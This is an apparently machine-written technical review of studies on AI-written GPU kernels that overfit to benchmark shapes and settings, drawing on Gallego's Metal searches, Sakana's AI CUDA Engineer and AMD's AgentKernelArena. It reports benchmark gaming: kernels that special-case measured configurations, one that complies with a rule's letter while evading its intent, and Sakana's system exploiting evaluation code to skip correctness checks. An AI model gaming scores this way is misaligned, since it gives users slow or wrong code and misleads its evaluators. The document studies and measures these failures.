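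The missing row may not look wrong. The code in Triton's tutorial, like the code for many kernels, allocates the output array without clearing it, so a row that the kernel never writes contains whatever was in that memory before. This could be zeros, nonsense or the right answer from an earlier run.

### Settings tuned to a few shapes

Larger tiles reuse each loaded number more. At each step along the sum, a 128 by 128 tile loads 256 numbers and performs 16,384 multiplications, or 64 for each number loaded. For a 64 by 128 tile, the ratio is about 43. But larger tiles mean fewer tiles, which can leave multiprocessors idle, so the best tile size depends on the input shape.

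In the example above, suppose that a 64 by 128 tile takes half as long as a 128 by 128 one. At 1,408 rows, the 264 smaller tiles take two half-length waves, the same time as the larger tiles. In practice the larger tiles would be faster because they reuse more data. At 1,409 rows, the 276 smaller tiles need three half-length waves, or 1.5 units of time, while the larger tiles need 2. A search that measures only 1,408 rows would choose the larger tiles, even though they are slower at 1,409. The kernel gives correct answers at every shape, so only a timing test at other shapes would reveal the problem.

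This kind of overfitting is older than AI-written kernels. *A Few Fit Most* (Hochgraf and Pai, 2025) studied automatic tuning programs, which try many combinations of tile size and other settings and keep the fastest. The default matrix multiplication in CLBlast, an open-source library, was tuned for multiplying two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices. On the Mali-G71, a mobile GPU, it reached less than 15% of the best possible speed at some other sizes. One of those sizes had the same 1,024 by 1,024 output and differed only in that each output element was the sum of more products.

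One remedy is to tune again for each new shape, as Triton's tutorial does by trying 16 settings on NVIDIA GPUs whenever M, N or K changes. This is slow if shapes keep changing. On an NVIDIA Quadro, Hochgraf and Pai found that compiling one version of the kernel took about as long as running it 900 times. They had more success with a small set of kernels, each chosen to do well on a range of inputs. These kernels often came within 10% of the best possible speed.

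Poor settings don't always come from tuning on the wrong shapes. The language models in *Prior Knowledge or Search?* kept choosing the same settings even when the prompt gave the exact input size. To find out what this cost, Redko and colleagues kept the code of each kernel fixed and tried other settings by hand:

| Operation and size | Models' usual setting | Best setting found | Slowdown from the usual setting |
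|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, 256 × 4,096 | 256 threads | 256 threads | None |
| Softmax, 1,024 × 16,384 | 256 threads | 1,024 threads | 1.76x |
| Matrix multiplication, 32 × 32 × 32 | Tiles of 32 × 32 × 32 | Tiles of 16 × 8 × 64 | 1.03x |
| Matrix multiplication, 4,096 × 2,048 × 4,096 | Tiles of 32 × 32 × 32 | Tiles of 64 × 64 × 64 | 1.68x |

For a third operation, a fused convolution, the usual setting was never more than 3% slower than the best, so the slowdown varies a lot between operations. A benchmark that measured softmax only at 256 × 4,096 would make the models' usual setting look well tuned.

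### Exact-size branches

A kernel can also check for particular sizes and run different code for each. This is a problem when the general path is poor. If the general path is good, this is the guard and fallback described earlier, and the check is the only overhead.

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, ran language models in search loops that timed Apple GPU kernels on a few configurations. Gallego then tested each winning kernel on a configuration the search had not used. GPT-5.5 wrote a three-dimensional Fourier transform kernel that had fast code for the sizes timed during the search. For other sizes, the kernel used a method that takes about N² steps for length N, while a fast Fourier transform takes roughly N log₂ N. For 256 points, that is 65,536 steps compared with 2,048.

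The winning kernel ran 2.95 times as fast as the seed kernel on the measured sizes but 0.23 times as fast on the held-out size, so replacing the seed with it would have made computation slower at other sizes. If GPT-5.5 had kept the seed kernel as its fallback, the held-out figure would have been about 1.

When a kernel branches on shape and the measured shapes never reach its general path, that path can be slow or return wrong answers without affecting the score.

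### Register spilling

If a thread needs more registers than it can have, the compiler moves some of its values to much slower memory. Programmers call this spilling. The kernel still gives the right answer, but it may spend much of its time moving values back and forth.

In Gallego's study, Claude Opus 4.7 sped up a multiplication routine in a cryptographic kernel by giving each thread small lookup tables of 16 entries. In the kernel's measured mode, the compiler copies the routine into the main code three times, and the kernel ran at 2.10 times the seed's speed. In the held-out mode, the compiler makes 15 copies, which need more registers than are available, and the kernel ran at 0.34 times the seed's speed. The mode changed here rather than the shape, but shape can have the same effect. A thread on an NVIDIA GPU can use at most 255 registers, so a kernel that keeps one value per channel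 in registers has room for 64 channels but not for 512.

The evidence comes from a single kernel, and Opus 4.7 did not find the 2.10x improvement again when Gallego repeated the search. The case shows that spilling can reverse a large gain, but gives little indication of how often it does. The slowdown would also be hard to spot by reading the code, because the new routine contained no branch on the mode. The model's ten rounds of reasoning contained no mention of the mode in which its kernel became slow.

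## Kernels that recognise the benchmark configuration

The Fourier transform kernel with the slow general path and the cryptographic kernel that ran out of registers both come from Gallego's *Gaming Without an Attacker*, published in August 2026. Gallego counts how often a kernel that wins on the measured configurations loses its advantage on a new one, and examines the code for the cause of each failure. Many of the failed kernels contain a fingerprint, meaning code or behaviour that depends on recognising a benchmark configuration, although the models were not instructed to exploit the benchmark.

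### How the searches ran

All 22 tasks use Metal, Apple's language for GPU programs. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) introduced ten of them earlier in the year. These are scientific computations, such as simulating waves or the gravity between bodies. The other 12, called Metal-ZK, come from cryptography. Most are parts of zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it.

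Gallego ran one search for each task with each of three models: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. All searches ran on the same Apple M1 Pro chip. In each round, the model wrote one new kernel and the harness tested it on three configurations. The new kernel replaced the current best only if it scored higher. Nearly all searches lasted 10 to 15 rounds.

The harness expresses a kernel's speed on each configuration as a fraction of the roofline limit. The score is the geometric mean of the three fractions, or zero if any output is wrong. After each round, the model receives the score and the kernel's time and correctness on every measured configuration. Gallego proves that even a yes-or-no comparison in each round can be enough to inflate a score, and this harness returns far more information. In the cryptographic searches, if three correct attempts in a row come close to the best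 score without beating it, the harness also prompts the model to try a structurally different approach.

When a search ended, the harness ran the seed kernel and the winning kernel on one held-out configuration and never showed the model the result. If s is the winner's speedup over the seed on a given configuration, the two measures are

in-distribution speedup = (s₁ × s₂ × s₃)^(1/3), over the three measured configurations

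held-out speedup = s on the held-out configuration

The roofline limits cancel because they are the same for both kernels. A search produces a win if its in-distribution speedup is at least 1.05. The win transfers if the kernel is also correct on the held-out configuration and at least 1.05 times as fast as the seed there.

### Sixteen wins that did not transfer

Of the 65 searches that finished, 53 produced wins, and 16 of those (30%) did not transfer. The rate was similar in the two suites: 7 of 21 scientific wins and 9 of 32 cryptographic ones. Gallego sorted the failures by mechanism:

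| What went wrong | Kernels | Result on the held-out configuration |
|---|---|---|
| The search tuned one configuration path and neglected another | 9 | Correct, but the speedup was gone |
| The kernel had an error on a path that the search never ran | 2 | Wrong |
| The kernel fitted the statistics of the measured cases | 3 | Correct, but the speedup was gone |
| There was no headroom left, or the difference was noise | 2 | Correct, with little or no speedup |

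Eight of the nine kernels with a neglected path gave correct results but ran slower than the seed on the held-out configuration, so a correctness check alone would have passed all eight.

### Special cases for the measured sizes

Of the correct scientific kernels, GPT-5.5's Fourier transform had the largest gap between its speedup on the measured sizes (2.95) and on the held-out size (0.23). The search measured cubes with sides of 32, 64 and 128, and the kernel has a separate fast routine for each length. These routines share a table of 64 precomputed constants that covers lengths only up to 128. The held-out cube has a side of 256, so the kernel uses its slow general path.

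That path does about 32 times as much arithmetic as the seed, but the kernel ran only about four times slower, presumably because the seed spent much of its time moving data. On the same cube, Gallego measured GPT-5.5's kernel at 8.5% of the hardware limit, Opus's at 42% and Gemini's at 45%. Gemini's kernel had gained much less during the search, with a speedup of 1.19, but it kept that gain at the new size, with a speedup of 1.20. In its first stages, threads swap values directly instead of going through shared memory. The later stages run in a loop that repeats as many times as the length requires, so the kernel doesn't need a separate path at 256. GPT-5.5's kernel, the slowest of the three on that cube, had the best measured score.

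Opus made a more dangerous mistake in a kernel for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method of drawing random samples from a probability distribution. The number of dimensions, d, was 8, 16 or 32 in the measured cases and 24 in the held-out one. Opus wrote a routine that the compiler compiles separately for each of the three measured values, so that every array has exactly the right size and every loop unrolls fully. This made the kernel eight times as fast at d = 8 in a single round, and its final in-distribution speedup was 10.6.

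The code that chooses between the copies checks whether d is 8, then whether it is 16, and uses the copy for 32 in every other case. At d = 24, the kernel therefore processes 32 entries where the data have only 24. The covariance of the samples, which describes how the dimensions vary together, was about ten standard deviations from its target. As with the 64-channel kernel, the program raised no error. The mistake may be even harder to notice here because the output is supposed to be random.

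Gemini made the same optimisation but kept a general routine for other values of d. Its speedup was 10.7 on the measured sizes and 17.6 at the held-out size, d = 24, so including a sound fallback slowed it little or not at all. GPT-5.5 also had a general routine, but it added a fourth special copy for d = 24. Its speedup of 18.6 at that size is therefore weaker evidence about other sizes than Gemini's 17.6.

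### Neglected settings in the cryptographic kernels

Sumcheck is a procedure for verifying a very large sum without recomputing it. In each round, the kernel multiplies matching entries from d tables and adds up the products. The measured cases all had d = 2 and used arithmetic modulo the Goldilocks prime, 2⁶⁴ − 2³² + 1. The held-out case had d = 3 and used the smaller BabyBear prime, 2³¹ − 2²⁷ + 1.

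Opus's kernel reads d from memory and checks whether it is 2, the value used in the measured cases. If it is, the kernel runs a short fixed sequence with three multiplications for each pair of entries. Any other value goes to a general loop, whose speed did not affect the kernel's score in the search. The speedup was 8.14 on the measured cases and 0.90 on the held-out one. To prevent this kind of specialisation, the task description forbade building configuration values into the code as compile-time constants, but Opus's kernel complies with that rule because it reads d at run time.

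A fingerprint does not have to involve a branch. The cryptographic kernel that spilled its registers performs carry-less multiplication, which is binary multiplication without carrying between digits. Opus's version scored 2.10 on the measured cases and 0.34 in the held-out mode. Gemini's scored 3.44 and 4.13, and GPT-5.5's scored 4.25 and 4.49. Gemini's kernel splits each multiplication into smaller ones and keeps a single running total, which needs few registers. The Gemini and GPT-5.5 kernels were both faster than Opus's on the measured cases and in the held-out mode, so Opus's kernel had not traded generality for the best speed.

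The other correctness failure was a wrong number in code that the search never ran. In a task that proves that every entry of one list appears in another, Gemini wrote separate arithmetic for Goldilocks and BabyBear. Programs often compute remainders by multiplying by a precomputed constant, which avoids slow division. For BabyBear, that constant is 2⁶⁴ divided by the prime and rounded down, or 9,162,596,893. Gemini's constant was off by 5, which is enough to give wrong remainders for some products. All the measured cases used Goldilocks, so the kernel was credited with a speedup of 36.5 despite the error. GPT-5.5's kernel for the same task used the right constant and had speedups of 46.0 and 27.2.

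This is a different kind of failure from the one in Opus's sampler. Gemini's code was meant to support the other field but contained an arithmetic error, while Opus's sampler passed a size to code that could not handle it.

### Fitting the data instead of the shape

In one task, the kernel adds points on an elliptic curve into buckets, and each input number determines which bucket a point goes to. The held-out test used 2¹⁴ points, one of the measured sizes, and changed only the distribution of the input numbers. The measured cases used uniformly distributed numbers, which spread the points evenly over the buckets, while the held-out case put about 38% of the points in a single bucket.

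Gemini's kernel gave each bucket to one thread, which added that bucket's points one after another. Each thread had about one point to add at a time when the points were spread evenly, but with an uneven spread most threads waited for the one with the crowded bucket, and the speedup fell from 6.87 to 1.02. Opus's kernel used a shared list long enough for the expected number of points, with a slow path for overflow, and its speedup fell from 8.36 to 1.18. That is just above the threshold, so it counts as a transfer even though the kernel lost nearly all of its gain.

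Both kernels assume that the buckets fill evenly, which is reasonable for some uses and was true of every case given to the models. Neither kernel contains a branch that recognises a benchmark configuration.

### How many of the failures are shape overfitting

A kernel that fails when the modulus or the data distribution changes has overfitted to its benchmark, but not to the input shape. The held-out configurations in the scientific suite differ from the measured ones only in size, while all but one of those in the cryptographic suite change another setting, such as the modulus, the hash mode or the data distribution. The exception is a longer number-theoretic transform. Two of the three models made no gain on it, so it can account for at most one of the nine cryptographic failures.

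That leaves seven failures, or possibly eight, that came from a change in size alone. The seven scientific ones were:

| Kernel | Model | Measured sizes | Held-out size | In-distribution speedup | Held-out speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform | GPT-5.5 | 32³, 64³, 128³ | 256³ | 2.95 | 0.23 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Opus 4.7 | d = 8, 16, 32 | d = 24 | 10.6 | Wrong output |
| Ising model of magnetism | GPT-5.5 | 256², 1,024², 2,048² | 1,536² | 1.09 | 0.88 |
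| Ising model of magnetism | Opus 4.7 | 256², 1,024², 2,048² | 1,536² | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| Lattice Boltzmann fluid flow | Opus 4.7 | 64², 128², 256² | 192² | 1.46 | 0.97 |
| Lattice Boltzmann fluid flow | GPT-5.5 | 64², 128², 256² | 192² | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Wave equation | Opus 4.7 | 64³, 160³, 192³ | 128³ | 1.26 | 1.00 |

In every task here except the Fourier transform, the held-out size lies between two measured ones. Measuring a wide range of sizes was therefore not enough to prevent overfitting within that range.

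The first two failures would do real damage in use. The other five are much milder, and timing noise makes some of them doubtful. In a heat-flow task, neither Opus nor GPT-5.5 beat the seed, so the final comparison timed the seed kernel against itself. The speedup should have been 1, but Gallego reports 0.86 in one case and 0.82 in the other. If the Ising timings were equally noisy, a kernel with a true speedup of 1.13 could easily have been measured at 0.94.

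Noise of that size would not explain why the two lattice Boltzmann kernels lost their speedups. There was also room to improve at 192², where Gemini's kernel reached 93% of the hardware limit, compared with 79% for Opus's and 82% for GPT-5.5's. The wave-equation kernel, however, had hardly any room to improve on the held-out size, where it ran at 97% of the limit.

A kernel that only matches the seed's speed at a new size is also harmless. The user gets the same result as from a specialised kernel with a sound guard and fallback, although the measured speedup overstates the kernel's usefulness. On a strict reading, the scientific suite contains two clear cases of shape overfitting among 21 wins, plus two Ising kernels that may have become slightly slower. This is well below the headline rate of 30%, which combines failures on new sizes with failures on other settings and doesn't distinguish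 lost speedups from new slowdowns.

### The 37 wins that transferred

Four of the 37 winning kernels that passed the held-out test had code written specifically for the held-out setting, which the descriptions of three cryptographic tasks had named by mistake. Gallego confirmed the link by removing the names from the descriptions and running the searches again. The headline figure includes all four as transfers. Leaving them out would raise the failure rate to 16 of 49, or 33%.

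The other 33 include large speedups that held up when the task changed substantially. Opus's kernel for a sum over points on an elliptic curve scored 2.70 on the measured curve and 2.71 on another curve with a different modulus. It reads the modulus from memory and passes it to every arithmetic routine, so both curves run the same code. Opus also sped up a chain of hashes by a factor of 17.3 on the measured cases and 17.5 on the held-out one. In the scientific suite, all three models wrote faster kernels for a plasma-physics equation, with held-out speedups of 1.86 to 2.91, close to the measured ones.

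Fifteen of the 33 kernels had at least as large a speedup on the held-out configuration as on the measured ones, while four kept less than half of theirs. The speedup of Opus's kernel for the list-lookup task fell from 44.0 to 4.80, which still passes easily. Because a kernel can lose most of its speedup and still count as a transfer, the pass rate doesn't measure how much of the speedup carries over.

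No model consistently wrote kernels that generalised. All six of Gemini's wins in the scientific suite transferred, and Gallego at first judged it the most robust of the three models. But Gemini's cryptographic kernels later included one with the wrong constant, one that depended on evenly filled buckets, and a sumcheck kernel that was fast only for Goldilocks arithmetic.

### How reliable the classification is

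Claude Fable 5, a language model, sorted the failures into categories. It looked at each search separately, with access to the code, prompts, responses and measurements, and followed a fixed list of rules. It had to cite specific evidence for every label, such as a line of code or measurements showing that the hardware was already near its limit. Scripts then checked that the quoted code and numbers were real, and Gallego reviewed all the labels. Claude Fable 5 comes from the same company as Opus 4.7, one of the models tested, but anyone can check its evidence against the published files.

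A second language model graded 21 of the searches without seeing the first set of labels. These were the 16 failures and five other searches whose kernels had special code for the held-out setting. The two graders agreed on 15 of the 21. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement was 0.71 and kappa was 0.62, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about a quarter of the cases. This is moderately good agreement for a five-category scheme.

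Four of the six disagreements concerned the 16 failures. For Opus's carry-less multiplication and Gemini's sumcheck kernel, the graders described the same mechanism but disagreed on whether a kernel without a new branch can count as recognising a configuration. The second grader also attributed the losses of Opus's Ising and lattice Boltzmann kernels to noise. Using the second grader's labels would change the breakdown from nine neglected paths, two errors, three statistical fits and two harmless cases to seven, two, three and four. The total would still be 16, because it depends on measurements rather than on how a grader reads the code.

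### Repeating the searches

Each combination of task and model had only one search in the main study, and a language model may write something quite different the next time. Gallego repeated three of Opus's cryptographic searches once each:

| Task | First search: measured, held-out | Repeat: measured, held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | 17.3, 17.5 | 17.6, 17.6 |
| Sumcheck | 8.14, 0.89 | 5.3, 0.89 |
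| Carry-less multiplication | 2.10, 0.34 | No win |

The sumcheck result is the most interesting because different code caused the same slowdown. Opus had rewritten the multiplication for Goldilocks and left the seed's BabyBear version unchanged. The new kernel never checks whether d is 2. In further tests at a single table size, it was 3.7 to 11 times as fast as the seed with Goldilocks and 0.85 to 1.17 times as fast with BabyBear. Gallego concludes that the fingerprint varies from one search to the next, while the gap between measured and held-out performance comes from the task and the pressure to score well on it.

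Two failed kernels are weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since only one of the failures recurred. Results also varied when Gallego reran nine cryptographic searches with the original wording, as a control for the task-description experiment. All nine had passed the held-out test in the main study, but only seven passed this time. Both failures were on a lattice-based encryption task, where Opus's kernel gave wrong results and Gemini's ran at 0.54 times the seed's speed. Whether a model overfits on a given task therefore depends partly on luck.

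### What the 30% can be used for

The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 20% to 44% if the 53 wins are treated as independent. The true uncertainty is larger because the same tasks recur with different models.

Each task also has only one held-out configuration. A kernel that passed at d = 24 might still fail at d = 23, so the 37 transfers may include kernels that fail at other configurations. But Gallego chose many of the held-out configurations to expose likely shortcuts. The one for the elliptic-curve sum, for example, changes the modulus, a constant derived from it and the number of significant digits together. An ordinary user's next input would usually be less demanding, so the 30% is a failure rate on tests designed to expose failures. Gallego presents the work as evidence that these failures exist and how they arise, not as a full comparison of models.

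Whether a specialised kernel slows down on a new configuration also depends on the hardware. An M1 Pro differs from the data-centre GPUs that run most language models in its register limits, cache sizes and memory speed, so a speedup of 0.34 caused by register spilling might be higher or lower on those GPUs. A wrong constant or a bad size check would give wrong answers on any chip.

Newer models have also replaced the three that Gallego tested. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. The failure rate could fall if stronger models write better general paths, as GPT-5.5 did when it got the BabyBear constant right, or rise if they find faster special cases for the scored configurations.

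## Benchmark kernels re-tested on unseen shapes

Gallego's failure rate of 30% mixes changes in size with changes in other settings. Two other studies ran kernels that AI systems had already optimised on input shapes the systems had not seen. One is from Sakana AI, which built a tougher benchmark after outsiders failed to confirm its speedups. The other is from the chip maker AMD and covers many more tasks.

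### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Robert Tjarko Lange and others at Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, which translates PyTorch code into CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programs, and then searches for faster versions. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), outside analysts could not verify them. Sakana AI then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

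Seven months later, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, tried a newer version of the search on 200 KernelBench tasks. Their average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49 when they excluded exploitable tasks. They removed a task if its outputs were all close to zero, hardly varied between random seeds, were nearly uniform along an axis or barely depended on the input. They also removed tasks whose PyTorch baseline a language model judged inefficient. Nearly 90 of the 200 tasks met at least one of these criteria. None of the criteria concerns input shape, although Veit cites the drop in speedup as evidence of broken shape claims.

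Lange and colleagues print the code of two exploits, and neither speedup depends on the input shape. One kernel ran 124 times as fast as PyTorch by replacing the softmax of a single number with 1, which it always equals. The other, which multiplies a diagonal matrix by a full one, ran 51 times as fast because it scales each row by one number, while the benchmark's PyTorch code performs a full matrix multiplication.

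The diagonal-matrix kernel also has a shape bug, which the paper does not discuss. Each block covers 128 columns, and threads past the right edge of the matrix should write nothing, but in this kernel they write zeros. Because rows are stored one after another in memory, the zeros land at the start of the next row. With 4,100 columns, they would land on the first 124 entries, and the output there would depend on which thread wrote last. The bug has no effect if the width is a multiple of 128 and the height a multiple of 8, so the kernel passed KernelBench's check, which uses a single size that meets both conditions.

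### Kernels timed at one size

Lange and colleagues then built robust-kbench, whose tasks come from a small digit-recognition network, an image model and two kinds of transformer. A kernel has to match PyTorch to within 0.00001 at several input sizes, with different initial weights and random seeds. In each of the search's ten rounds, a group of language models proposed eight kernels, and AI checkers chose four to run on the GPU. The search timed each kernel on only one configuration, so it rewarded speed at a single input size even though kernels had to be correct at several.

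To see whether the speed carried over, Lange and colleagues timed three of the resulting kernels on shapes that the search had not used:

| Kernel | Speedup over PyTorch at the tuned size | On unseen shapes |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm, which rescales each row of numbers | 12.52 | Performance fell |
| Linear-ReLU, a matrix multiplication followed by ReLU | 2.65 | Performance fell |
| ResNet block, several layers of an image model | 2.49 | Speedup held |

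They interpret the first two results as overfitting to the tuned shape. Their published configuration for a related task, the backward pass of a linear layer, suggests how this could happen. The harness times a batch of 64 with 128 inputs and 10 outputs, while the correctness tests also include layers with 4,096 inputs and outputs. At the same batch size, the larger layer needs about 13,000 times as many multiplications. A kernel can outperform PyTorch at the small size mainly by avoiding launch overhead, but at the large size it has to compete with PyTorch's highly tuned matrix multiplication.

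The LayerNorm result is harder to interpret because the speedup depends so much on the baseline. The same kernel ran 12.52 times as fast as one PyTorch baseline and 0.18 times as fast as the other. The results table lists ordinary PyTorch as the slower baseline and compiled PyTorch as the faster one, but the text implies the reverse. Whichever is correct, a speedup can fall at a new size because the baseline runs more efficiently there, even if the new kernel is as close to the hardware limit as before.

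Lange and colleagues do not explain why the ResNet block kept its speedup. One plausible reason is that much of the gain came from fusing steps, which saves memory traffic at any size, as with the GELU kernel described earlier. The speedup held up less well on different hardware, falling from 2.49 on an H100, which the search had used, to 1.34 on an RTX 4090 and 1.40 on an A6000.

Three kernels are enough to show that timing kernels at one size during a search sometimes produces a kernel that is fast mainly at that size, but far too few to estimate how often this happens. The language models used, including o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, are also old.

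### AMD's benchmark

Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernelArena*, tested coding agents, which can edit files, compile code and run tests on their own. The benchmark has 196 tasks in three categories:

- In 24 HIP-to-HIP tasks, the agent speeds up an existing kernel in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA.
- In 148 Triton-to-Triton tasks, it speeds up an existing Triton kernel. Most of these come from vLLM.
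- In 24 PyTorch-to-HIP tasks, it writes a HIP kernel from scratch, given only PyTorch code. The operations are the same as in the HIP-to-HIP tasks.

Younesian and colleagues gave each agent an hour per task and told it to produce up to three versions. They ran every combination of agent and model three times on an AMD MI300X. The score is 20 points for compiling, plus 100 for correct output, plus 100 times the speedup, averaged over the visible shapes.

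Unlike KernelBench, the benchmark gives the agent several shapes per task. In a later article, Younesian and colleagues describe a task for RMSNorm, a simpler variant of LayerNorm, with five shapes from 32 × 128 to 512 × 4,096. Every dimension is a power of two, so a kernel without masks could easily pass at all five shapes.

These are the results on the visible shapes. Each cell gives the share of correct kernels, followed by the geometric mean speedup of the correct ones:

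| Agent and model | HIP-to-HIP tasks | Triton-to-Triton tasks | PyTorch-to-HIP tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 98.6%, 3.31 | 99.8%, 1.30 | 97.2%, 4.53 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 100%, 2.81 | 100%, 1.26 | 100%, 3.79 |
| Cursor, Opus 4.7 | 95.8%, 2.97 | 100%, 1.31 | 100%, 4.64 |
| Cursor, Opus 4.6 | 100%, 2.42 | 100%, 1.18 | 98.6%, 4.49 |
| Cursor, GPT-5.4 | 100%, 2.67 | 100%, 1.10 | 69.4%, 2.19 |
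| Cursor, GPT-5.3-Codex | 100%, 2.15 | 99.3%, 1.04 | 88.9%, 2.76 |
| Cursor, Composer 2 | 98.6%, 1.33 | 97.7%, 1.01 | 100%, 3.05 |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 100%, 2.28 | 99.3%, 1.06 | 100%, 3.79 |

For the test on unseen shapes, Cursor with Opus 4.6 read the code and tests of each task and wrote eight new configurations. These included batches of one, much larger and smaller arrays, long thin arrays, awkward sizes such as 37 and 4,003, and sizes from real transformers. The harness then ran both the original code and the agent's kernel on them. The main measure is

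conditional correctness = tasks on which both are correct ÷ tasks on which the original is correct

This avoids blaming an agent for a limit the original kernel already had. It counts tasks, so it doesn't show how many of the eight configurations a failing kernel got wrong.

| Category | Correct on visible shapes | Conditional correctness on unseen shapes | Speedup on unseen shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
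| HIP-to-HIP | 95.8–100% | 93.6–100% | Higher for most combinations |
| Triton-to-Triton | 97.7–100% | 90.9–99.4% | Mean within 10% of the visible figure |
| PyTorch-to-HIP | 69.4–100% | 59.7–90.3% | Higher, among kernels that stayed correct |

Younesian and colleagues conclude that edits to existing kernels largely carry over to new shapes, while agents that write kernels from scratch often hardcode the shapes they were shown. The largest drop in correctness they report is about 40%.

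### Compilation failures in the 40% figure

Cursor with GPT-5.4 had the largest drop, at 59.7%. It also did badly on the visible shapes, where only 69.4% of its PyTorch-to-HIP kernels compiled. The rest usually failed because of a mistake in the code that connects the kernel to Python. A kernel that does not compile fails at every shape, so its failure is not evidence of shape overfitting.

The 59.7% appears to include these kernels. Three runs of 24 tasks make 72 attempts, and 43 out of 72 is 59.7%. Younesian and colleagues report that 8 to 11 of the 24 tasks regressed in each run, leaving 54% to 67%. Those percentages are correct only if they are calculated over all 24 tasks, including the seven or so that did not compile.

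On the visible shapes, 50 of the 72 kernels were correct. If the other 22 were all counted as regressions, only seven of the 29 failures on unseen shapes came from kernels that had worked on the visible ones. In that case, the other 43 of the 50 working kernels, or 86%, passed both tests.

Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex produced 72 PyTorch-to-HIP kernels, all correct on the visible shapes. On new shapes, 65 were still correct, a conditional correctness of 90.3%. The seven failures were about 10% of its working kernels, while the previous combination's seven failures were about 14%. With so few kernels, the difference could easily be chance. (An appendix gives Cursor with Opus 4.6 a slightly higher conditional correctness, 92%, which doesn't fit the range reported in the main text.)

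This correction also weakens the correlation that Younesian and colleagues observe between a model's compilation errors and its poor results on unseen shapes. They suggest that the models with the most compilation errors hardcode more, but if a kernel that doesn't compile counts as a failure in both tests, some of the correlation is automatic.

### Hardcoded limits

Younesian and colleagues found direct evidence of hardcoding. Cursor with Opus 4.7 wrote a feed-forward layer that ran 9.6 times as fast as PyTorch on the visible shapes, but the kernel reserved shared memory for at most 32 rows, and an unseen configuration had 64. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 sped up a loss function by a factor of 28.9, but its kernel was limited to 32 channels and failed on an input with 37.

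Both kernels stopped with an error message that named the limit, unlike the 64-channel kernel discussed earlier, which returned a wrong number.

The paper presents the loss function as an example of writing from scratch, but the function is labeled as a HIP-to-HIP task. So an agent can evidently also add a hardcoded limit while editing a working kernel.

The Triton failures were more varied. In one task, Composer 2 used an operation that requires the number of bins to be a power of two, as it was in every visible shape. In another, Opus 4.6's kernel ran without an error, but its output differed from the correct one by as much as 4.70 on an unseen shape. Younesian and colleagues attribute this to rounding errors that build up at other sequence lengths. Unless the outputs are very large, an error of that size could also come from a bug in how the kernel divides the sequence.

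### Why edited kernels held up better

An existing kernel usually has masks, loops that adapt to the input and code that calculates the number of blocks. An agent that changes only the tile size keeps all of this, but one that starts from PyTorch has to write it, and the visible tests may pass even if it leaves something out. Younesian and colleagues similarly argue that editing working code offers fewer opportunities to add assumptions about shape.

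Comparing HIP-to-HIP with PyTorch-to-HIP is a good way to test this, since the operations, the language and the GPU are the same. But the two categories do not face equally hard tests. If a starting HIP kernel fails at a width of 37 and the agent's edited version also fails there, conditional correctness does not count it as a regression. In the PyTorch-to-HIP version of the same task, the original is presumably the PyTorch module, which handles a width of 37. A new kernel with the same limit would then count as a failure.

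This may matter in practice because Younesian and colleagues used a language model to help generate the starting HIP kernels from the PyTorch modules, and then reviewed them by hand, instead of using long-established library code. The starting kernels could have had some of the same hidden limits as the agents' kernels, though the manual review presumably removed many. A fairer comparison would check the kernels from both categories against PyTorch on the same unseen shapes, without excluding any.

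Agents may also have changed some of the existing kernels very little. The geometric mean speedup of the Triton kernels was between 1.01 and 1.31, and Composer 2 made only 40.5% of them faster. A kernel that is almost the same as the original will generalise almost as well, so the high conditional correctness may partly reflect how little the agents changed the kernels.

These explanations are compatible, and the difference between editing kernels and writing them from scratch is probably real. For GPT-5.4, though, the difference looks much smaller after correcting for compilation failures. At least 93.6% of its edited HIP kernels passed the test on unseen shapes, compared with about 86% of the working kernels it wrote from scratch.

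### What the speed figures can hide

Younesian and colleagues measure the loss of speed with a generalisation gap:

gap = (mean speedup on visible shapes − mean speedup on unseen shapes) ÷ mean speedup on visible shapes

For Triton kernels, the gap was less than 0.1 in either direction for every combination. But the formula uses the mean, which a few very large speedups can dominate. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had a mean Triton speedup of 2.11, even though 90% of its kernels had speedups of 1.88 or less.

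An arithmetic mean can hide widespread losses. Suppose, hypothetically, that 147 kernels have a speedup of 1.15 on the visible shapes and one has a speedup of 100, for a mean of 1.82. If the 147 kernels lose their entire gain on unseen shapes and the other kernel keeps its speedup, the mean falls to 1.67, a relative gap of only 0.08. A small gap therefore doesn't rule out that ordinary kernels lost everything they gained. The geometric mean would fall from 1.19 to 1.03, which makes the loss much easier to see.

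In the HIP results, by contrast, the mean speedup with Opus 4.7 in Cursor was 23% higher on unseen shapes. Younesian and colleagues suggest that some of these shapes let the kernel do more work in parallel. Larger inputs can also raise the speedup even when the kernel itself is no better. Suppose each launch has a fixed overhead of 10 microseconds and the new kernel halves the remaining time. If the remaining time was 10 microseconds, the total falls from 20 to 15, a speedup of 1.33. If a larger input had made it 40, the total would fall from 50 to 30, a speedup of 1.67.

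The speed figures also exclude any kernel that gave wrong results on the unseen shapes. The loss function kernel had a speedup of 28.9 on the visible shapes, but it rejects some inputs and so has no speedup on them.

### How common the problem is

Lange and colleagues required kernels to be correct at several sizes but timed them at only one, and they found a loss of speed. Younesian and colleagues checked both correctness and speed at several sizes, and the average speedup mostly held. This fits the idea that kernels generalise better on whichever property, correctness or speed, the search tests at several sizes. The support is weak because the two studies also used different models, hardware and operations.

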